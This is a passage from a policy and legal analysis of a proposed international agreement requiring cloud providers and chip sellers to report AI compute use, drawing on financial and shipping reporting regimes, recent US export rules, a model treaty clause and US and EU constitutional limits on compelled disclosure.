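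The EU already requires owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report on energy performance, including installed power and data traffic. A site with about 360 chips would reach that threshold, at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed for the California run. These reports show that a large data centre exists but do not include its customers' names.

A cloud provider can count chip-hours more easily than it can tell what the chips were doing. A big training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside world. Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns, and one classifier reached 95% accuracy in telling apart AI jobs of ten different designs. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, and a customer with something to hide would behave differently. Even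 with a 5% error rate, a provider that checked 200 large jobs would get about ten wrong and might report innocent customers to a government. A legal duty on providers should therefore cover only chip-hours, which they bill for anyway, and leave developers to explain what they used them for.

Reporting by cloud providers is weakest where the developer and the provider are the same company. Google trains on its own chips in its own data centres, so a report from its cloud division would not be independent evidence. Heim and colleagues raise a similar concern about close partnerships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, since both firms gain if the developer moves faster. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly direct inspections. For a company that owns its chips, the seller's invoices are the best independent record, because they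 can be used to estimate the most computing the company could have done.

### Bank accounts

Tax authorities have faced a similar problem, since taxpayers must make the declaration but their banks have the records. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), under which foreign banks report accounts held by Americans. Congress has no direct power over these banks, so it put pressure on them through their American income. Anyone who pays American interest or dividends to a bank that refuses to take part must withhold 30% of the payment.

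The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) put many banks in conflict with their own countries' laws. A French bank that sent a customer's balance to Washington could break French law, and one that didn't would lose 30% of certain US payments to withholding. FATCA required banks to ask the customer to waive the protection of local law, and to close the account if the customer refused. In some countries a bank couldn't lawfully do that either.

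From 2012 the US Treasury dealt with the conflict by making agreements with other governments, which now number more than 100. They follow two models:

- Under Model 1, the bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which passes the data to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) within nine months of the end of the year. The partner government passes a law that requires the reports, so the bank is obeying domestic law, which overrides the older secrecy rule. In return, the United States treats the country's banks as compliant and no longer expects them to close accounts.
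- Under Model 2, the bank reports directly to the IRS, and its government gives it permission to do so. Switzerland chose this model. Swiss criminal law forbids people to carry out official acts for a foreign state without authorisation, so the agreement authorises the banks. If an existing customer won't consent, the bank reports only combined figures, and the IRS then asks the Swiss government for the details.

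Most governments chose Model 1, and in 2024 Switzerland signed an agreement to switch to it. If Model 1 were applied to compute, the Norwegian data-centre owner would report through Norway's national authority. A country with strict secrecy rules can then change those rules itself instead of asking its companies to break them.

Under FATCA, the United States sends some partners information about their residents' American accounts, but less than it receives, and it leaves out account balances. European governments accepted this imbalance because their banks needed access to American markets, but China would not accept a similar one for compute reports.

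In 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) turned Model 1 into a multilateral scheme, the Common Reporting Standard. A bank asks each customer where they are resident for tax, collects a tax number, and reports to its own country's tax authority, which sends the information to the customer's home country. If the account belongs to a shell company, the bank has to find out who controls the company. More than 100 jurisdictions take part, including China. In 2023 they exchanged data on about 134 million accounts, which held nearly €12 trillion.

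Governments that join the OECD's multilateral agreement choose which other members to exchange data with. Each gives the secretariat a list, and exchange begins once two governments have listed each other and both have the necessary laws and data protection. A compute agreement could start this way among countries that trust each other, although it would achieve little until the United States and China listed each other.

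The OECD scheme has no equivalent of the 30% withholding tax. It relies on peer reviews and on financial centres' concern for their reputations. The United States has not joined, so a European who wants to hide money can still turn to an American bank, much as a developer could turn to a country outside a compute agreement.

Control over advanced chips is the closest equivalent, for compute reporting, to the leverage that dollars give FATCA. Heim and colleagues, like Belfield, suggest denying advanced chips to countries without adequate oversight. They warn that this could hurt American chip companies and would work only while the United States and its allies keep their lead in making chips.

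### Payment messages

The FATCA and OECD schemes collect the same types of data every year. The European Union and the United States have a different arrangement for payment messages, in which the US government requests specific data from a private company when it wants it.

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries international payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed data from SWIFT's American computer centre and searched it for terrorist financing. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006, and at the end of 2009 SWIFT stopped keeping messages from within Europe in the United States. The United States and the European Union then needed an agreement for the Treasury to keep getting those messages. The European Parliament rejected an interim version in February 2010, and the present agreement took effect that August.

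Under Article 4, the US Treasury serves its request on the provider and sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency, with supporting documents. The request must identify the data as clearly as possible, explain why the Treasury needs it, and be as narrow as possible. Europol checks whether the request meets these requirements and tells the provider. Once Europol approves, the request is binding in the EU as well as in the United States, and SWIFT must hand over the data.

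A private European company can have a legal duty to answer a foreign government ministry, with a European agency deciding whether each request is proper. A compute agreement could use the same procedure when a supplier's report and a developer's declaration don't match. The body that receives the reports would ask the cloud provider for one customer's usage logs over a particular period, and the provider would have to comply once an independent reviewer approved the request.

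The reviewer must be willing to refuse requests. Europol's data-protection supervisors inspected the first requests in late 2010 and found them nearly identical and too vague to check properly. They also found that Europol had approved the requests partly on information it received orally. Europol has some interest in approving requests, because it can ask the Treasury to search the data for Europol's own investigations. Between the United States and China, a panel with one member from each side and a neutral chair might work, provided that it had a short deadline and that any request it had not answered by then counted as approved.

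### Ship fuel

In shipping, reporting requirements are tied to the equipment, in this case the ship. Since 2019, ships of 5,000 gross tonnes or more have had to record their fuel use, distance travelled and hours under way. These ships produce about 85% of the carbon dioxide from international shipping.

The ship's operator sends the year's figures to the flag state, the country that registers the ship, by the end of March. The flag state verifies them or authorises another body to do so, usually a classification society, which is a private organisation that also inspects ships for safety. If the figures pass, the ship gets a statement of compliance by the end of May, and the flag state sends the data to the International Maritime Organization (IMO) within a month. The ship has to carry the statement, so an inspector in any port can ask for it.

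Ship operators have to report fuel use even though the customer often chooses the route and pays for the fuel. Data-centre operators could likewise have to report compute use whoever rents the chips, which would avoid arguments about which customer counts as the developer. In shipping, a verifier can also check the ship's log against the fuel supplier's delivery note, a copy of which the supplier keeps for three years. Verifiers could check reported compute against cloud invoices in the same way.

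An agreement on compute should avoid some features of the shipping system. Owners generally choose and pay the classification society, and some flag states are reluctant to police ships that bring them registration fees. The IMO also removes each ship's identity before it shares the data with governments. Anonymous data is good enough for measuring total emissions, but it couldn't be used to find out whether one customer had rented chips in several countries. The IMO's identification numbers are worth copying. A ship keeps the same number for life, even if its name, owner and flag change, and a data centre could have a permanent number too.

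### The American proposals of 2024

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed two rules that would have created duties like these for compute. The first, proposed in January, would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text. Before opening an account, a provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email, phone number and IP addresses, and verify the customer's identity. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who had substantial control of it or owned at least 25%. The provider would also have had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and make sure that its foreign resellers ran the same checks.

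The provider would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when it learned of a transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, according to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*. That is close to the report an agreement would require, but the rule did not cover customers whose owners were all American. A provider would have had to report a Norwegian company renting chips in Texas for such training, but not OpenAI. A foreign government would want reports on American developers instead. Heim and colleagues wanted the identity checks extended to domestic developers of advanced models.

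The department appears never to have finished this rule, and AGORA still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. The part on AI training relied on the revoked 2023 executive order. The identity checks also rely on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so they would be easier to revive.

The other proposal is a rule on large training runs and clusters that BIS proposed in September 2024 but has not finalized. The text in the Federal Register (2024) covers a cluster above the order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second only if links faster than 300 gigabits a second connect its machines. Anyone who had such a cluster, or planned to get one within six months, would have had to notify BIS by the 15th of April, July, October or January, then answer its questions within 30 days. An owner that fell below the threshold would have had to confirm each quarter for seven quarters that it had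 nothing to report.

BIS expected the new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. However, the cluster threshold was too high. A site with 50,000 of the hypothetical developer's chips would have half the peak performance at which reporting was required, yet at 40% utilisation it could do 10^26 operations in 58 days. The developer would still have had to report the run under the same proposal, but nobody would have had to report the site, so BIS would have had no site report to compare with the developer's figure.

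### The rule on remote access

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips requires suppliers to find out more about their customers than either proposal would, though its purpose is export control. Before the rule, a company could legally rent chips to customers it could not legally ship them to. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that in 2009, and again in 2014, BIS interpreted its export rules as not covering computing capacity provided through the cloud. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

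A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another restricted country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Each of the invented developer's chips does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 16,000 units, so the threshold is 750 chips. Running all year at 40% utilisation, 750 chips would do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the EU's reporting threshold.

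Much of the Commerce Department's export rule for advanced AI chips would be useful in a disclosure agreement. The rule counts computing across data centres that share work over a network. It also extends beyond the direct customer, so it covers a firm that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data-centre operator won't identify its customers, the rule presumes the supplier knows that the use is prohibited. Few suppliers will want to take that risk, so operators outside the United States have a strong reason to disclose their customers.

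Like FATCA, the rule relies on intermediaries, but it doesn't require data centres to report chip-hours regularly, so most of what suppliers learn will stay in their own files. The exception is a monthly report required under an exemption for American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may now need to know about their customers' customers and how they use the chips, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. A treaty that relied on intermediaries would face the same contract problem and would need a transition period. BIS gave data centres that already serve restricted companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

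### Bills on the location of chips

Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" to show where they are. The Commerce Department could choose among several kinds, including inspections, statements by the owner and signals from the chip. With signals, the chip answers a message from a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within 10 milliseconds means it is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light.

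The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

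The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move the evidence, rather than random or short-notice ones. The OPCW also gives several days' notice before inspecting ordinary chemical plants, but a chemical plant is much harder to move than a rack of chips.

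In early December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to add the bill to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. He was the last leader whose agreement was needed. The same deal includes two other bills on China's access to chips and chip-making equipment. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. A separate Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give Commerce clearer authority to license the rental of chips, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

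Reports on chip locations would help an agreement a little. They could show, for example, that 50,000 chips are still in Norway, but not who is using them. The Chip Security Act also covers only exported chips, so it would provide no information about a data centre in Texas. China therefore has no reason to treat the Act as a disclosure measure.

### A clause for intermediaries

The provisions below continue the model clause for developers and use the same unit, a standard chip-hour. The thresholds are illustrative.

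7. **Providers.** Each party shall require by law that a company that rents out AI chips, and that has its headquarters or data centres in the party's territory, report every quarter on each customer that used more than 5 million standard chip-hours in the previous 12 months. The report shall give the chip-hours, dates and locations.
8. **Customers.** The provider shall identify the customer's ultimate parent company, looking through subsidiaries and resellers, and shall report the developer's reference number for any declared run. It shall not supply more than 5 million chip-hours to a customer that refuses to identify its parent.
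9. **Own use.** A company that uses its own chips shall report itself as a customer.
10. **Sellers.** A chip seller shall report each sale of more than 1,000 chips, with the buyer and the delivery address.
11. **Adding up.** The receiving body shall add together the chip-hours of all customers with the same ultimate parent over 12 months. If the total exceeds the trigger for developers and the parent's declarations don't account for it, the receiving body shall ask the parent's home state to explain.

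At two dollars per chip-hour, a customer would have to spend $10 million to use 5 million chip-hours, so most cloud customers would never appear in a report. This also limits the intrusion on their privacy.

### One run, three providers

Suppose a California developer wants to train a large model without declaring it. It rents 50,000 chips in Norway for 50 days, saves the model, and copies it to a provider in Canada and later to one in Japan. All four countries have joined the agreement. The Japanese provider sells to a reseller in Singapore, which hasn't joined.

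| Provider | Name on the bill | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | The developer | 60 million |
| Canada | The developer's subsidiary in Delaware | 60 million |
| Japan | The reseller in Singapore | 60 million |

The whole run uses 180 million chip-hours, or about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The developer should declare it, because the model clause counts earlier training of the same weights. Each provider sees only 60 million chip-hours, so none would file a report if providers had the same 70 million chip-hour trigger as the developer.

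With the lower threshold of 5 million, all three file, and the developer would have to spread the run over more than 36 providers to avoid any filing. It would be hard to find that many, because few firms have thousands of chips to spare. Heim and colleagues compare splitting runs to breaking up a bank transfer to stay under a reporting limit.

The receiving body now has three reports under three different names, each for fewer than 70 million chip-hours. The duty to name the ultimate parent links the Delaware subsidiary to the developer, which brings the total to 120 million and already exceeds the trigger. It also requires the Japanese provider to ask the reseller who its customer is, which brings the total to 180 million.

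BIS's method of counting linked data centres together would probably not have worked here, because the three sites belong to unrelated firms and never share work over a network. The developer copies a file from one site to the next. The reference number wouldn't have worked either, because a developer that hides a run has no number to give. The number does help to clear honest companies. If the developer had declared the run, all three reports would have carried the same number, and their figures would have added up to the declared total.

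A total of 180 million chip-hours doesn't prove that the developer trained a model. It could have used them to answer customers' questions, and many firms above the trigger would have a similar explanation, so the United States, as the home state, would have to ask how the developer used them. Cloud providers also meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, so their logs might show a few terabytes moving from Norway to Canada on the day one contract ended and the other began. Transfers of that size are routine, but an investigator would ask what the data was.

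Under the OECD's bank-account rule, Norway, Canada and Japan would have sent their reports only to the United States, because the customer is American. Only the US government could then have added them up, and it might prefer not to expose one of its leading companies. The clause therefore has the receiving body add up the reports. If Japan hadn't joined, the receiving body would still have found 120 million chip-hours, but it would have known about the chips in Japan only from the American company that sold them.

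## Constitutional limits on compelling disclosure

The clauses for developers and intermediaries would require companies to give a government facts that many would rather keep private. An American company could ask a court to strike down the implementing law, and the government could not defend the law by citing the treaty.

A US military court in England tried Clarice Covert without a jury for killing her husband, an Air Force sergeant. The court relied on an act of Congress and an agreement with Britain. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court upheld an order freeing her, and four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the President from the Constitution's restraints. A treaty may let Congress legislate on more subjects, as *Missouri v. Holland* allowed, but it can't reduce anyone's constitutional rights. Companies have most of those rights, including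 free speech, protection from unreasonable searches, and compensation when the government takes their property.

Drafters can avoid conflicts with constitutional rights by allowing for those rights in the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspected government may take account of its constitutional obligations on searches and property when it decides how much access to give. A compute treaty should include a similar provision for every kind of inspection. Otherwise, an American company could win a constitutional challenge in court and leave the United States in breach of the treaty.

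### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent, so a company can challenge a duty to report as compelled speech. American courts have three tests for such laws, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out from the most demanding to the least:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what somebody says. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
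- The *Central Hudson* test, from a 1980 case about New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case in which Ohio made a lawyer who advertised "no win, no fee" add that losing clients might still owe costs. The government can require statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and aren't unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

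A declaration that a training run used 216 million chip-hours is clearly factual, but it is less clearly commercial speech. Commercial speech traditionally means speech that proposes a sale, and a confidential form does not propose one.

The requirement that a compelled disclosure be "uncontroversial" has also become harder to meet. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is a controversial topic. Sokhansanj and Arnold recount that lower courts have since rejected cancer warnings for glyphosate and acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the risk. Nobody disagrees about what a chip-hour is, but a form that asked developers how likely their models were to cause a catastrophe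 would face this problem.

Many of the leading American developers are headquartered in California, so the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, would probably hear an early challenge. Its most helpful precedent for a compute agreement is *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), which concerned an Oregon law requiring drug makers to report economic information about their products to a state agency. The court classed these reports as commercial speech. It found that the law met intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* because Oregon had substantial interests in transparency and in helping buyers negotiate, according to FindLaw. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the drug makers' association, PhRMA (2026), complained that the ruling applies intermediate scrutiny to every government reporting requirement that covers "product-specific" information.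 If that reading is right, the government could defend a required report on the compute behind a commercial model fairly easily. A report on a model used only inside the company would be harder to defend, because there is no product for anyone to buy.

The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes a 2–1 ruling of 9 November 2026 that let California make large companies disclose their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The majority found that the state probably can't make them disclose the emissions of independent suppliers and customers, or predict their climate-related financial risks. By the same reasoning, a rule requiring developers to disclose their own chip-hours should be allowed. A cloud provider's report also concerns its own machines and bills, although a duty to identify a reseller's customers is closer to the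 supplier and customer disclosures that the majority ruled against. Notice before a training run requires a prediction too, but only of a number that the company has already budgeted for. The partial dissent would have blocked even the disclosure of companies' own emissions, reasoning that facts don't become commercial speech just because investors find them useful. That argument would apply with more force to chip-hours.

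A disclosure requirement is easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge if companies file in confidence, because they don't have to address the public or carry a message that undercuts their own. If the purpose is to inform security officials, confidential filing also goes no further than necessary, whereas publication would. Courts have long accepted requirements to file tax returns and similar forms with hardly any discussion of speech.

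Courts may block a badly designed disclosure requirement even if the reports stay confidential. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content, even though the state had to keep the assessments confidential. The same year it ruled against a requirement that social media companies report to the state on how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and misinformation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* describes. Both laws required companies to give opinions on contested subjects. A compute report that required companies to sort their work into "capabilities" and "safety" would have a milder version of the same defect, which is another reason to prefer plain categories such as serving customers and idle machines.

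### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and a trade secret can be property. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data in order to register its pesticides, and the agency could use that data for competitors' applications or release it to the public. The Supreme Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted each item:

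| Date of submission | What the law said then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Agency must protect designated trade secrets | Disclosure could be a taking |
| From October 1978 | Agency may use and disclose the data on stated terms | No taking |

A developer that knows the disclosure rules before it trains a model can't reasonably expect more favorable ones. An implementing law should therefore require detailed records only for training runs that start after it takes effect. If it also covered a model trained in 2025, the developer could argue that it had invested expecting its methods to stay private. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) makes this point about California's training-data law, which covers models released since 2022.

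Under *Monsanto*, confidentiality matters because an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. A developer that files records with an office bound to secrecy keeps that right, but the government might destroy it by passing the records to foreign officials who have no duty to keep them confidential. California's SB 53 avoids much of this problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

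Advance notice may not be enough by itself, because Monsanto received registration of its pesticides in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that permission to sell ordinary produce, such as raisins, isn't a special benefit for which the government can demand property. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish the lists. The companies were already giving the federal government a combined list in confidence. No American law requires a licence to train a model, so a developer could argue that it gets nothing in return for its records.

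PhRMA raised a similar objection in the Oregon case, because the state can publish a drug maker's trade secrets when it judges that this serves the public interest. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim. Oregon's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) defends the ruling, arguing that the mere possibility of future publication doesn't make the whole law invalid. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, the drug makers have also asked the Supreme Court whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever expect to keep their trade secrets. AI companies are not highly regulated, so they have a better argument than drug makers on this point.

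The usual remedy for a taking is money. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court declined to block disclosure because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by requiring the US government to disprove the claim or pay when a company shows some evidence that an international inspector took or leaked its proprietary information. A compute law could copy that provision, but compensation for a leading developer's training methods might be many times the cost of the California run. Congress would probably want the detailed records to stay with the company for that reason alone.

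### xAI v. Bonta

The first major test of these arguments against an AI disclosure law concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind it. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
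- the number of data points, for which a range will do, and their types
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law exempts systems that serve only security, aircraft operation or national defence. It doesn't require developers to disclose compute, and it has no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj expects California to enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law.

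xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It posted a short summary the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets, but argued that full compliance would. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. xAI made three claims: that California was taking its property, that it was compelling speech, and that the law was too vague to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. If the attorney general accepts theirs as sufficient, Sokhansanj writes, xAI will struggle to show that compliance has to reveal anything valuable.

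On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. He agreed that xAI could sue, because California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found the property claim too general, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. A developer that wants to resist a compute treaty will need to be more specific, which is difficult if it wants to keep those details secret.

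xAI's speech claim came closer to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints Bernal's reasoning. Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. xAI had argued that the law was meant to influence what its models say by exposing biased data. Bernal found no such aim in the statute and traced the talk of bias to a labour federation that had supported the bill.

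Bernal then applied *Central Hudson* instead of the easier *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He was not persuaded that a description of the training data would be useless to every consumer. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to. The vagueness claim did not persuade him either, and he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

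xAI appealed that month. California's brief calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state with an argument for a more relaxed test. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that also backs the law, adds a safety argument in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026): removing dangerous material from training data is probably the best protection against misuse for biological and similar weapons, and outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done it. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the drug-price and climate decisions, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had published no decision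 by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

A win for California would only partly help a compute agreement. Bernal relied on what consumers might learn, but they would learn nothing from a confidential report to a national authority. The government would have to rely on national security instead, which is a stronger interest but has little to do with commerce. A court might therefore decide that the report is not commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. A short form with a high reporting threshold could survive strict scrutiny, since courts readily accept national security as a compelling interest, but no court has ruled on such a form.

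### Warrants for inspectors

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does little to limit the government's power to require written reports. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to demand reports that are within their authority, reasonably specific and relevant. In 1974 it upheld rules requiring banks to report large cash transactions to the Treasury, a duty similar to the one cloud providers would have.

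Visits are harder to compel than records. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical business owner turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Court sided with the owner. But the government could get a warrant without evidence of a violation by showing that it had picked the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as a random draw.

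The Court has excused "closely regulated" businesses from the warrant rule. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it let police inspect a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant because three conditions were met: the state had a substantial interest, surprise was necessary, and the statute limited who could inspect, when and what. AI developers don't easily fit this category, since in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four such industries (liquor, guns, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels.

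*Patel* concerned a city rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court held that a hotel must first have a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker. A cloud provider that received a demand for one customer's usage logs could insist on the same. An international panel whose silence counted as approval, as suggested above for requests between the United States and China, would probably not satisfy an American court. The implementing law should therefore let the provider go to a federal judge before it has to comply.

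The Chemical Weapons Convention already brings foreign inspectors into American plants under these rules. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required officials to get a warrant if an owner refuses entry. Officials need only an administrative warrant of the *Barlow's* kind for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, based on probable cause. The 1998 act implementing the convention also protects companies. American officials accompany the international team, but not staff of the EPA or the federal workplace-safety agency, who might use the visit to look for other violations. Samples may not leave the country for analysis.

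Most of this would work for compute. Officials could choose declared data centres at random and get an administrative warrant for any that refused inspection. For an undeclared run, such as the one spread over Norway, Canada and Japan, the providers' reports of 180 million chip-hours might well be probable cause, provided that Congress had made failure to declare a crime. But the 1998 act also keeps chemical inspectors away from a company's research data as far as the convention permits, and the same provision would ruin a compute agreement. Training records are research data, and without them an inspector could count the chips but not check what they had computed.

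### Usage figures and encrypted data

Lisa Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* (2025) that the government may require cloud providers to disclose objective figures about their customers, such as how much computing a customer used and how long a run lasted, but probably not a customer's decrypted data.

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers have no Fourth Amendment protection for the numbers they dial, because they pass them to the phone company. Bills and usage logs are similar, since compute providers need them to run the business. Under the First Amendment, a duty to report names, payment details and chip-hours would probably pass the *Zauderer* test, because these are plain facts that providers already collect. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks probably wouldn't, because the provider would have to form an opinion.

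Customers' data is different because customers have taken steps to hide it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption that customers can set up so that the provider has no key. They also offer confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data from the provider while it is being processed. Lu compares this to locking a briefcase. She adds that courts have become less willing to say that people give up their privacy by using a phone or an online service, notably in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned mobile phone location records.

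A provider that searches customers' data only because a law compels it to may also count as a government agent and need a warrant, as the police would. Federal law requires online platforms to report child abuse images they find but not to search for them, and courts have relied on that difference in holding that platforms weren't government agents. Commerce's 2024 proposal did not require providers to search for training runs, so Lu thinks it would not have made them government agents.

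She also argues that the government can't make providers write software to break their own encryption. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and a provider that built a back door would contradict its own promises to customers. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got in by other means and no court settled the question. This is the weaker half of her case, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its best-known ruling that code is speech, and courts still separate code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, has also disputed the privacy argument, arguing that encryption can't create a right to privacy any more than writing in a foreign language does.

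A compute agreement can avoid this dispute because the model clause for providers covers only usage figures and the customer's identity. Lu concedes that such limits reduce what regulators can learn from the scheme.

### European limits

European courts would hold a compute agreement to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and an international mandate wouldn't excuse a breach. In the 2008 *Kadi* case, the Court of Justice annulled EU sanctions on a Saudi businessman because he was given no chance to answer the evidence against him, even though the sanctions carried out a Security Council resolution. In 2017, the court ruled that the EU could not conclude a draft passenger-data agreement with Canada because parts of it violated privacy rights.

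A developer could invoke the EU Charter's freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), right to property (Article 17) and protection of private life and premises (Article 7). Under Article 52, a law may limit these rights if it respects their essence and is proportionate. A European court would therefore ask whether officials could achieve their aim with less information, and would not need to decide whether a disclosure form is commercial speech.

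The Court of Justice of the European Union considers who can see disclosed information. In 2022 it struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' true owners to the general public, but it left the authorities' access intact. The court is more lenient on inspections than the US Supreme Court. It allows the European Commission to search a company's offices in a competition case without a warrant, as long as judges can fully review the search afterwards.

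Europe protects companies from self-incrimination more than the United States does, where companies have no such privilege. Since the *Orkem* judgment of 1989, the European Commission has been able to make a company hand over documents and state facts, but not answer questions in a way that admits a violation. A European authority could therefore ask a developer how many chip-hours it used in March, but could not make it explain why it had broken the law by omitting them.

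### The records in order of legal risk

The ranking covers the four classes of developers' records, from chip inventory to detailed log, and three other items a drafter might request. It assumes that companies report confidentially to an American national authority on training runs that start after the law takes effect. The order is a judgement about how American courts would probably rule. A broad win for xAI would move the run totals lower in the ranking.

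| Rank, safest first | Record | Main legal risk | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventory of a company's chips | Very little, since it is a count of equipment | Reporting numbers as ranges |
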